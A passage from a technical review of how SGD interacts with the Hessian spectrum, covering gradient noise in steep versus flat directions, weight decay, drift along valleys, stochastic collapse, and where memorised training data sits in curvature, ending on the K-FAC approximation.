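If the flat weight b now starts at 30, its gradient is only 0.3, so a accounts for 99.9% of the gradient's squared length. After 1,000 steps, b has moved from 30 to about 4, and its part of the loss has fallen from 4.5 to 0.08. The part from a is still 5. Top-only training would freeze b and leave the loss unchanged, whereas bulk-only training would freeze a and lower the loss by as much as training both weights did.

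This kind of overshooting happens at the edge of stability, where sharpness has reached about 2/η (η is the learning rate). Song and colleagues took the MLP to that edge by training it with the full batch at a learning rate of 0.1. Again, training stalled when restricted to the top eigenvectors and worked when restricted to the bulk. In their main experiments, though, sharpness was below 2/η, so without gradient noise the weights would have settled on the valley floor.

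To confirm that noise was responsible, they switched the MLP from SGD to full-batch gradient descent at step 20,000. The gradient's top part shrank almost to nothing. When they switched another run from full-batch training to SGD, the top part quickly grew back to nearly all of the gradient. Yet the two methods took the weights along almost the same path. Small sideways displacements were enough to change the gradient's direction without changing where training was going.

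Song and colleagues reproduce this with a loss of two weights,

L = ½(1000x² + y²),

which is the average of two examples' losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. SGD picks one example at random for each step, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Suppose the weights are on the valley floor at x = 0 and y = 0.5. The full gradient along x is zero, but the two examples have gradients of +50 and −50 there, so a single step moves x by 0.005 to one side. The full gradient is then 5 along x and 0.5 along y. About 99% of its squared length lies along x, although 91% of the remaining loss lies along y.

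The argument that a step along g_top should lower the loss ignores curvature and noise. Along one eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, a step changes the loss on average by

−ηg² + ½η²λ(g² + σ²),

where g is the full gradient along that direction and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The loss therefore falls on average only if

η < 2g² / (λ(g² + σ²)).

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, derive this condition for quadratic losses with any number of directions. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5 in the example above, the limit is about 0.00008 for x and 0.4 for y. The learning rate of 0.0001 lies between the two, so a step along x raises the loss on average and a step along y lowers it. The paper also proves that when the gap between large and small eigenvalues is wide, a range of learning rates with this effect exists unless almost all of the gradient already lies in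 the top directions. The proof assumes that the Hessian stays fixed during training, but a real network's Hessian changes.

### Noise in the steep directions, progress in the flat ones

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, measured how much the gradient varied over 30 consecutive steps while a small transformer trained on SST2. The variance was far higher in the top directions than in the rest of weight space. We would expect gradient noise to concentrate there, because the Gauss-Newton term and the noise covariance are both built from the gradients of single examples. A direction in which these gradients are large therefore tends to have both high curvature and high noise. But the measured variance also includes changes in the gradient as the weights bounce from side to side, so it does not isolate the noise.

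When Song and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch steps, the gradient still turned toward the top eigenvectors. This happens because the same displacement produces a gradient 1,000 times larger where the curvature is 1,000 times higher.

A near-zero eigenvalue means that the slope hardly changes as the weights move along the eigenvector, so the loss can still fall steadily in that direction. Song and colleagues compare the loss to a valley with steep sides and a gently descending floor. Low curvature therefore doesn't mean that a direction holds only noise or disposable detail. Bulk-only training worked, so SGD must keep at least some of what it learns outside the top directions.

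Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, use a similar picture, a river running through a valley, to explain why the loss of a language model stays high for a long time and then drops sharply at the end when the learning rate is held high for most of training and then cut quickly. They argue that the high rate makes the weights bounce between the hillsides but also carries them quickly down the river, and that the cut lets them settle onto the river, so that the loss reflects the progress already made. As evidence, they report that the loss along a straight line between two sets of weights is valley-shaped when both come from the high-rate phase and falls smoothly when both come from the final phase.

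Wen and colleagues also suggest that highly predictable tokens, which often involve facts, shape the flat river, while tokens with many plausible continuations create the steep hillsides. They show that this can happen in a toy model that predicts each token only from the one before it. If this holds for real language models, some of the most reliable knowledge is learned along flat directions. However, their idealised theory has a single flat direction and steep ones everywhere else, whereas measured spectra have a few steep directions and a huge number of flat ones.

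### Scaling the two parts separately

Zhou and colleagues split each training step into the part along the Hessian's large-eigenvalue directions and the rest, then multiplied the two parts by separate factors. In a transformer with 2 million weights, changing the factor on the first part between 0.1 and 3 hardly affected how fast the loss fell, but higher values caused more spikes. Tripling only the rest of the step sped up training considerably, while tripling both parts made training diverge.

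Zhou and colleagues then halved the top part of each update and quadrupled the rest while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100. After 50 epochs, both networks matched the test accuracy that well-tuned SGD with momentum reached after 200. With similar settings, a vision transformer on ImageNet and two language models of 72 and 134 million weights needed about half as many steps as with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Computing Hessian eigenvectors would have been too slow for these models, so the researchers estimated the top directions separately for each block of weights, from the directions in which recent updates varied most. The larger experiments show that damping the oscillating part of the updates helps, but they test the Hessian's own directions only approximately.

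Common optimisers may already work this way. Song and colleagues computed an effective learning rate for each part of the gradient over the first 1,000 steps of training a transformer with the full batch.

| Optimiser | Top directions | All other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
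| Adam | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Training was faster when the learning rate in the other directions was higher. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with SGD and Adam. SGD's steps lined up with the leading eigenvectors, more closely for larger eigenvalues, while the alignment of Adam's steps stayed below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gur-Ari and colleagues had found that the gradient still lies mostly in the top directions when a network trains with Adam. The two results are compatible because Adam rescales the gradient before taking a step.

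### What the steep directions contribute

Top-only SGD can reduce the loss at the very start of training. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) switched an MLP on MNIST-5k to top-only SGD after 30 steps. The loss kept falling until about step 50, faster than with bulk-only SGD. This fits the hypothesis's claim that networks quickly learn, along steep directions, what many examples share.

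Later in training, the top part of each step seems to limit sharpness. Song and colleagues found that top-only SGD lowers sharpness and bulk-only SGD raises it faster than ordinary SGD does. Zakarin and Singh used bulk-only SGD from the first step and found that large eigenvalues kept growing instead of levelling off. At higher learning rates, the loss often diverged. Raising the learning rate after a switch to bulk-only SGD made the loss fall faster for a while, but then training became unstable.

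The evidence on test accuracy is mixed. Zakarin and Singh scaled the top and bulk parts of each step separately when training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger bulk steps gave the lowest training loss, but giving more weight to the top part gave the highest test accuracy. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with the opposite weighting, using full datasets and larger networks. The amount of data may explain the difference, since a network can lower its loss on 5,000 images by memorising them, but neither group tested this.

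### How flat are the directions that do the learning?

In these experiments, "bulk" means every direction outside the top K eigenvectors. Besides the directions with near-zero eigenvalues, it includes those of the second group of up to K(K − 1) smaller outliers that Papyan found (up to 90 for ten classes). Bulk-only SGD could therefore make much of its progress in directions of moderate curvature, so the experiments show that learning continues outside the steepest directions but not whether it continues in the flattest ones.

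They also don't show how many of the remaining directions matter. Song and colleagues point out that in 2023 Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 within a 15-dimensional space without losing test accuracy. That space came from the path the weights had taken in an earlier run, not from the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. So useful learning may need few directions, if they are the right ones.

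*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that SGD made no progress when restricted to the "bulk" subspace of the training Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the trained weights change when the starting weights change. This seems to contradict bulk-only training, but the Jacobian's bulk is not the same space as the Hessian's bulk. In the same experiments, training still worked in each of two much smaller subspaces, of about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, with little harm to the final test loss.

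## What could make SGD erase what low-curvature directions hold?

During training, the weights change most slowly along the flattest directions, which is a problem for the forgetting hypothesis. Along a direction of curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)^t of it remains after t steps. If η is 0.1 and λ is 10, nothing remains after one step. If λ is 0.001, each step removes one part in 10,000, and the distance takes about 10,000 steps to fall to 37% of its starting value and about 46,000 to fall to 1%.

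Training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with batches of 128 takes about 78,000 steps. Even if the learning rate stayed at 0.1 throughout, a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 would keep almost half of its starting value, so plain gradient descent erases what flat directions hold last.

The fading here also affects only the starting value, not anything the network learned from the data. A mislabelled image stays in the training loss, so gradient descent keeps moving the weights toward fitting it, however slowly. To erase a fitted detail, something else has to push the weights away from the fit. In a flat direction the pull back toward the fit is weak, so a weak push might be enough.

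### Weight decay

Weight decay is the simplest such push. Suppose the training data alone would put x at the value x*. Weight decay of strength α adds ½αx² to the loss, and the minimum moves to

x = x* · λ/(λ + α).

The weights approach this point at a rate of η(λ + α) per step. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and α = 0.0005, a common setting for image classifiers. Each step count is the number of steps for the distance to the final value to fall to 37% of where it started.

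| Curvature λ | Steps without weight decay | Steps with weight decay | Share of the fitted value that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| 0.0005 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |

Weight decay therefore does what the hypothesis requires. It erases what directions with curvature well below α hold, and hardly affects those with curvature well above α. The erasing takes at most about 1/(ηα) steps, however flat the direction is and whatever the batch size. That is 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 but 200,000 at 0.01, so most of the erasing has to happen before the learning rate drops.

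In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, a single memorised image produced an eigenvalue of 0.0002. By the formula, weight decay leaves 29% of what the network stored to fit that image. With cross-entropy, the network would keep more than this if λ is the curvature after a confident fit, because the curvature and the image's gradient both grow as the network loses confidence in the label.

Some of what weight decay removes is not information about the data. In the earlier example with loss ½(ab − 1)², it pulls the weights along the curve ab = 1 from a = 2, b = ½ toward a = b = 1 without changing the output. In a batch-normalised layer, smaller weights give the same output but larger Hessian eigenvalues, so weight decay can even move the eigenvalues away from zero.

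The table was calculated for one quadratic direction, not measured on a classifier. Meterez and colleagues found a smooth spectrum in a transformer trained without weight decay. This fits the idea that weight decay helps create the spike at zero, but the finer resolution of their measurement could also explain the smoothness.

### How much noise reaches the flat directions

Gradient noise could also disturb what a flat direction holds, but it is weakest there. With squared error, the gradient of one example is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. If the size of the errors is unrelated to the size of the output gradients, the covariance of the noise from single examples is about 2L times the Gauss-Newton term, where L is the loss. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, conclude from this approximation that the noise is concentrated in the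 steep directions and shrinks as the loss shrinks. They measured the match between the noise covariance and the Gauss-Newton term in four kinds of model, including fully connected and convolutional networks, and it stayed close to 1, its maximum, throughout training.

To see how far such noise spreads the weights, suppose its variance along a direction is cλ, where c is a constant. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ and adds noise with variance η²cλ. The variance V of x stops changing when

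V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²cλ, which gives V = ηc/(2 − ηλ).

The curvature almost cancels out of V. With η = 0.1 and c = 1, V is 0.1 for a curvature of 10 and 0.05 for a curvature of 0.001. The steep direction reaches its V in one step, while the flat one takes about 5,000 steps to come close. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, V would eventually be thousands of times larger in the flat direction than in the steep one.

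This spread blurs a stored value but erases it only if the spread is larger than the value. In a direction that only one memorised image depends on, the noise may not even blur the value, because every non-zero step along that direction comes from that image and moves the weights toward fitting it, unless the step is so long that it overshoots.

Two studies from 2026 measured the link between noise and curvature more closely. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* compares the diagonals of the noise covariance and Fisher matrices midway through training. When the networks were trained with SGD, the cosine similarity was 1.000 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. However, the largest entries dominate cosine similarity, so these figures give little information about the flat directions.

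Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that the noise covariance can't be strictly proportional to the Hessian, because doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the noise covariance. Under their assumptions, the noise covariance is proportional to the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, while the full Hessian is the plain average of those Hessians. Examples with very high curvature therefore have more weight in the noise covariance than in the Hessian.

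They then fitted a power law, λ^γ, to the noise along the 1,000 steepest directions of single fully connected layers, and found γ close to 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. The difference comes from the examples with the highest curvature. With cross-entropy, their steepest directions tend to line up with those of the whole dataset. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each example's largest eigenvalue with the average, the cross-entropy exponent fell toward 1.

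If an exponent of 1.4 also held in the bulk, the spread V would be about 17 times smaller at a curvature of 0.001 than at a curvature of 1. This is an extrapolation, because Zhang and colleagues left the flattest directions out of their fits. It suggests that under cross-entropy, noise disturbs flat directions even less than the simple proportional model implies.

### Drift along a valley

Noise across a valley can still move the weights along it. Consider the loss

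L = ½(1 + y²)x².

Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, so the valley floor is flat along y. The curvature across the valley is 1 + y², so the valley is widest at y = 0 and narrows as |y| grows. Without noise, the weights stop wherever they reach the floor.

1. Noise along x keeps the weights off the floor. By the formula above, x² averages about ηc/2 when the learning rate is small.
2. Away from the floor, the loss slopes along y. The gradient along y is x²y, which averages ηcy/2.
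3. Each step therefore changes y by −η²cy/2 on average, and the weights drift toward the widest part of the valley.

With η = 0.1 and c = 0.01, each step removes 0.005% of y, so y falls to 37% in about 20,000 steps. Weight decay of 0.0005 would shrink y at the same rate. Halving the learning rate makes the drift take four times as many steps.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues first derived this drift in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), for networks trained with squared error and label noise, a fresh random error added to the label at every step. Among the weights that fit the training data perfectly, only those that locally minimise the average squared gradient of the network's output are stable. That quantity is proportional to the trace of the Gauss-Newton term. In one test, the task was to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of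 rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise, but the test error reached zero only with label noise, and much later.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and to the roughly 1/η² steps that the drift needs to travel any real distance. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, covered larger learning rates. They showed that SGD with label noise behaves as if the loss had an extra penalty with two factors. The first is the penalty's strength, ησ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. The second is a sum over the eigenvalues, in which each contributes

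−(1/2η) log(1 − ηλ/2), or about λ/4 when ηλ is small.

At a learning rate of 0.1, an eigenvalue of 0.001 adds 0.00025 to the penalty and an eigenvalue of 10 adds about 3.5, compared with 2.5 if the contribution were exactly λ/4. The penalty therefore applies to the whole spectrum but is strongest for the outliers. Larger learning rates and smaller batches strengthen it, and momentum of 0.9 makes it ten times stronger.

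Damian and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without weight decay. They started from two sets of weights that fitted every training image but did poorly on new ones. The first came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The second came from memorising random labels and then training on the correct ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%. They then trained both networks with SGD in batches of 256, flipping each label with a probability of 20% at every step. The trace fell and test accuracy rose. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from random weights, and the second came within one percentage point of it.

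This is direct evidence that noise can undo harmful leftovers of earlier training in a real classifier, but it does not show that the network forgot training examples. While the weights move along the valley floor, the network still fits every image, including the mislabelled ones. Drift along the floor can therefore erase only what the training data do not determine, such as leftovers of the starting weights. The drift could also remove part of a fitted detail if storing that detail raises the curvature elsewhere, because the penalty then competes with the loss much as weight decay does. With σ² = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256, the penalty's strength is 0.0004, close to a typical weight decay.

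Ordinary training also lacks fresh label noise. A network can memorise a fixed wrong label, and once it fits every label, SGD's noise disappears and the drift stops. Damian and colleagues point out that ordinary SGD would have stayed at both of their starting points. Blanc and colleagues note that label noise amounts to training on two copies of each example with different labels, which no network can fit. They suggest that ordinary SGD might drift similarly on data that are hard enough to fit, but that otherwise training may end before the network can "forget its initialization".

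### The drift does not always lead to flatter minima

The drift lowers the trace only if the noise has the right structure. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that SGD minimises the fluctuation of the gradient between batches, which differs from curvature. If a network has two outputs with label-noise variances of 1 and 0.01, the fluctuation is the squared gradient of the first output plus 0.01 times that of the second, while the trace weights both equally. A change that lowers the first squared gradient by 2 and raises the second by 100 reduces the fluctuation by 1 but raises the trace by 98.

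For deep linear networks, Xu and colleagues calculated the exact Hessian trace at which SGD settles. This trace is the lowest possible only when the noise is equally strong on every output, and very uneven noise can make it arbitrarily high. In experiments with fully connected, recurrent and transformer networks, more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions, with both squared error and cross-entropy. In their linear model, switching from SGD to full-batch training stopped sharpness from increasing.

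With general noise, SGD may not minimise any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which ordinary SGD cycles forever. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that, near a valley floor, Adam lowers a different measure of sharpness from the one SGD lowers. Drift toward flatter regions can also arise without noise. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) describes a rule that sets the length of each step from the current loss and gradient. Under the paper's assumptions, this rule produces a drift toward a lower largest eigenvalue, but the drift does not specifically affect the bulk.

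### Where the noise vanishes

In the valley example, SGD moves along the flat direction only because there is noise in the steep one. If the loss were ½(1 + y²)x⁴, the curvature at x = 0 would be zero along both x and y. The output would not respond to small changes in either weight. Every example's gradient would therefore be zero on the valley floor, even with random errors in the labels, and SGD would stop moving once it got there.

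Corlouer and Macé, in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, found this behaviour in simulations with one and two weights. Their models multiplied the input by a polynomial in the weights and learned from normally distributed data with noisy labels. In one landscape, a line of minima was flat along its length but curved across it. The noise made the weights zigzag along the line toward its flattest point, slowing as they approached. In the other, the line was flat in both directions. The weights stopped when they reached it and stayed the same distance from the flattest point.

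With one weight and two minima, every run that started in a sharp minimum eventually jumped the barrier to the flat one if the learning rate was high enough. When the starting minimum was already flat, no run moved to the even flatter one. Batch size had much less effect than the learning rate and the sharpness of the starting minimum. Corlouer and Macé prove that in their models the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a minimum, so the noise is zero along a direction of zero curvature.

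This is evidence against the idea that noise alone erases what the bulk holds, since the noise in flat directions is so weak that a detail stored there could survive. But the landscapes have only one or two weights, whereas a classifier has many steep directions, and its noise could cause drift along the flat ones. Corlouer and Macé also point out that their models are linear in the data and that large language models seldom train to a minimum.

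### Minima that SGD cannot stay in

The learning rate η limits which minima SGD can settle in. A minimum is linearly stable if small displacements from it do not grow. For full-batch gradient descent, this requires the largest Hessian eigenvalue to be below 2/η, the same limit as at the edge of stability, so this condition does not constrain the small eigenvalues.

SGD also has to remain stable when a batch contains the examples whose loss curves most sharply. Suppose only one memorised image uses a direction, and its loss has curvature h along it. When the image is in a batch of size B, the batch loss has curvature h/B along the direction, and a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh/B. Other batches leave the distance unchanged. The minimum is therefore stable along this direction only if h is below 2B/η.

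At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the limit for h is 20. Averaged over 50,000 images, this gives an eigenvalue of 0.0004, which is 50,000 times lower than the full-batch limit of 20. With batches of 128, the limit for h is 2,560, which gives an eigenvalue of about 0.05. Linear stability can thus rule out a way of storing a single image even though the full Hessian looks almost flat in the direction that stores it.

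But a network can often avoid this limit by fitting the image confidently. With cross-entropy, two classes, a batch size of 1 and a probability of 0.999 for the image's label, the squared gradient of the output could be as high as 20,000.

Several theoretical results limit the whole spectrum at a perfect fit with squared error. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a bound of 2/η on the trace for SGD, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, the eigenvalues could add up to no more than 20, so in a network with 11 million weights they would average less than 0.000002. This bound would force nearly all of them close to zero, whatever the network had learned or forgotten.

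*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that reducing the batch size can lower SGD's largest stable learning rate but never raise it. It also proves that this limit is the same for an algorithm that usually takes full-batch steps but, with a probability of about 1/B for batch size B, takes a step on a single example.

Wu and colleagues show that the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues can be at most about √B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate, if the noise matches the Gauss-Newton term closely. For a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100, the limit is about 100. Eleven million eigenvalues of 0.01 would give only about 33, so this bound barely constrains the bulk. They also prove that SGD leaves a minimum that violates their bound exponentially fast, and their experiments with VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 support the theory.

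*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), a review, describes an experiment that illustrates such an escape. Researchers trained a network on FashionMNIST with full-batch gradient descent until it had almost converged, then switched to SGD. The weights left the minimum they had been approaching and settled in another with a slightly lower test error. The review attributes this to linear stability, which for SGD also limits how much the curvature can vary between examples. But the second minimum also fits the training data, so the network may not have forgotten any training example.

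A high learning rate can also stop a network from fitting noise. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) describes a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units that learned a curve from 30 noisy points, using full-batch gradient descent without weight decay. Between 0.01 and 0.5, higher learning rates gave simpler curves with fewer straight pieces. This shows that the learning rate can affect memorisation without gradient noise, but not that the network first fitted the noisy points and later lost them.

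### Stochastic collapse

Gradient noise can also trap the weights in a simpler network, even where the training loss would push them out. If two hidden units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, every training example gives them the same gradient, so SGD keeps them identical. If all of a unit's weights are zero and its activation function outputs zero for a zero input, those weights stay at zero. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls such regions of weight space invariant sets and studies when noise draws the weights into them.

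Near such a region, the noise is proportional to the distance from it. Suppose that each step multiplies the difference between two units by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the difference grows on average. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical run has about 0.5% of the original difference left. A few runs with very large differences keep the average high.

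In the simplest case, the region attracts the weights if

L″ + ½D″ > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss across the region and D″ measures how quickly the noise grows with distance from it. D″ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. L″ can be negative, so strong noise can hold the weights at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the training loss. In a 2023 lecture, Ganguli (2023), in *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, one of the paper's authors, compared this to a cold mountain top surrounded by hot slopes. Heat moves a particle around on the slopes, but once it reaches the top it stays there.

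Chen and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns from a noisy teacher. The network fails to learn any pattern whose strength in the data is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the size of the gradient noise. With ζ = 1, this threshold is 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.01. A pattern of strength 0.03 therefore disappears at the higher rate. It can grow back if the rate is then cut to 0.01, but this takes longer the closer the pattern has come to zero. Since the weak patterns mostly reflect noise in the training data, losing them improves generalisation. This is close to what the forgetting hypothesis claims, although the network might never have learned those patterns.

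The evidence from real classifiers comes from a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, both with GELU instead of ReLU. After training, many layers contained large groups of units with almost identical incoming and outgoing weights. In the VGG-16, this collapse appeared only from the eighth convolutional layer onward, where the channel count doubles from 256 to 512. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units. The effect of batch size was irregular, which the simple formula does not predict.

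Chen and colleagues also varied how long they trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before cutting it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 steps. The longer they kept training at 0.1 after that, the fewer distinct units remained and the higher the test accuracy was after the cut. So units that had been distinct became identical while the loss barely changed.

Unlike drift along a valley, collapse adds eigenvalues to the bulk near zero. When two units are identical, making their weights slightly different does not change the network's output to first order, so the Gauss-Newton term gains a zero eigenvalue for every weight in one unit. That is about 9,200 eigenvalues for a channel between two 512-channel VGG-16 layers. Chen and colleagues counted units rather than eigenvalues and did not test whether the network had stopped fitting particular training images.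 Some of the merged units may have been duplicates that stored nothing unique.

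## Where in the spectrum does memorised data sit?

Merullo and colleagues (2025) found memorised content in the flattest weight directions. This seems to conflict with *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, in which Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) found that the loss curves sharply around images a network has memorised, such as mislabelled ones. The results differ partly because Garg and colleagues measured curvature with respect to an image's pixels, while Merullo and colleagues measured it with respect to the weights. The rest of the difference comes from averaging over the training set, since the loss can curve sharply in a weight direction for one memorised example but be nearly flat in that direction on average.

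### Curvature around a single image

Garg and colleagues randomly shifted each pixel of a training image up or down by 0.001 and measured the change in the gradient of that image's loss with respect to its pixels. They averaged the squared size of this change over ten random patterns and all training epochs to get one number per image, called the input curvature. Computing it requires training only one network.

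They compared it with a memorisation score that Feldman and Zhang released in 2020, after training thousands of networks to compute it. The score is the probability that a network gives an image its assigned label when trained on that image, minus the probability when trained without it. If the two are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.8. For a ResNet-18, the cosine similarity between the two measures was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These similarities are weaker evidence than they look, because neither measure is normally negative. Two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a cosine similarity of 0.75, although the baseline is lower for long-tailed lists like these.

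Their test with wrong labels is more convincing. They mislabelled between 1% and 10% of the training images, trained until the network had memorised them, and calculated how often a random mislabelled image had higher input curvature than a random correctly labelled one. With 1% wrong labels, the mislabelled image had higher curvature 100% of the time on MNIST, 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. With 10% wrong labels, the figures were 99.9%, 92.9% and 84.3%. When they trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, 36 of the 60 images with the highest curvature were duplicates that appear in the dataset under different labels.

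Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, proved that if the loss always lies between 0 and L, an image's memorisation score is at most its input curvature divided by L, plus a constant that is the same for every image. The constant can be far larger than any memorisation score, which can't exceed 1. One of its terms is (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training images and γ measures the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. With 50,000 images, L = 1 and a gap of 0.01, this term is about 2,000.

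The evidence connecting memorisation to curvature is mostly empirical. Ravikumar and colleagues used 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 100 trained on ImageNet, sorted the images into 50 groups by memorisation score, and plotted the highest curvature in each group. This maximum rose almost linearly with the score, except at the extremes. But it may differ a lot from the curvature of a typical image in the group.

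Input curvature, like weight curvature, depends on the network's confidence. Garg and colleagues found that it rose until the network began to overfit, then fell as the predictions became more confident. The most memorised images had higher curvature than average at every epoch. But late in training, the curvature at a single epoch matched the memorisation scores less well, so Garg and colleagues averaged it over all epochs to get a more reliable measure.

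In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended the measure to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images and on 128 or 10,240 photographs of faces. In the face models, the average curvature on new images began to differ from the average on training images at about the point when the models started to copy training images faster. In the ImageNet models, the loss on new images kept falling, so it did not reveal memorisation. But the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often a model copied it.

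### From one image to the whole training set

Input curvature and weight curvature are related. For a network with a single output w·x and a loss ℓ, the matrix of second derivatives is ℓ″wwᵀ with respect to the input x and ℓ″xxᵀ with respect to the weights w. Both grow with ℓ″, so an image that the network fits without much confidence tends to have high curvature of both kinds. However, images share the same weights but not the same pixels, and the Hessian averages their weight curvatures.

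Suppose there are 50,000 training images. If the loss on every image has a curvature of 1 along an eigenvector of the Hessian, the eigenvalue is 1. If only one image's loss curves along another eigenvector, with a curvature of 100, the eigenvalue is 100/50,000 = 0.002. The average loss is therefore 500 times flatter along the second eigenvector, even though the loss on that one image is 100 times more sharply curved.

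This works only if memorised images use different directions. If 500 images with a curvature of 100 shared one direction, its eigenvalue would be 1 again. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 5,000 images are mislabelled, and if they all shared one direction, its eigenvalue would be 10.

Chatterjee's coherent-gradients hypothesis is about this kind of sharing. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate it with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Each example has one input feature of its own and one that all of them share. Gradient descent from zero raises the shared weight to 0.8 and the four individual weights to 0.2. For a fifth example, which has the shared feature and a new one of its own, the model predicts 80% of the correct value. Without the shared feature, the model still fits the training examples but predicts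 zero for the fifth. The Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are one of 1.25 and three of 0.25 with the shared feature, and four of 0.25 without it.

To measure sharing in real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski use

N‖ḡ‖² / (average of ‖gᵢ‖²),

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, ḡ is the average gradient and N is the number of examples. The value is 1 if all gradients are perpendicular and N if they are identical, so it is roughly the number of examples that benefit from a step that helps one of them. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with N = 50,000, it peaked at about 40 in the first few epochs, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and ended near 1.

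They also trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on images of pure noise, which it could only memorise. In the first few layers, the value was close to 1, much lower than with real images. In the later, fully connected layers, it was about the same as with real images. This suggests that memorised images use separate directions in early layers but share directions in late ones.

Chatterjee had already tested whether networks memorise through weakly shared directions. For each weight, Chatterjee clipped the few largest and smallest of the 100 per-example gradients in a batch of MNIST digits, so that no small group of examples could move the weight far. When Chatterjee clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy never rose above the share of examples with correct labels, which was 77.5% when a quarter of the labels were shuffled. Clipping, like the Fisher penalty that Jastrzębski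 and colleagues used, prevents memorisation but doesn't undo it.

### The Kronecker-factored approximation

One way to find out what the flat directions store is to remove them from a trained network and test what it can no longer do. This requires the eigenvectors of the whole spectrum, which are infeasible to compute for large networks. Merullo and colleagues therefore used Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which estimates the Fisher matrix one layer at a time. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, list its other uses, including faster training, model pruning and tracing a prediction back to training examples.

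Let W be a layer's weight matrix, a the activations that enter the layer for one example, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is exactly gaᵀ. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) describes the approximations that K-FAC adds to this. It ignores curvature between layers, and it treats a and g as independent, which gives

F ≈ G ⊗ A,

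where A is the average of aaᵀ and G is the average of ggᵀ. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of G by the whole matrix A. Each eigenvalue of the result is an eigenvalue of G times an eigenvalue of A, and each eigenvector is a matrix uvᵀ of the same shape as W, built from an eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A.

For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the exact Fisher matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries, whereas A and G together have about 10 million.

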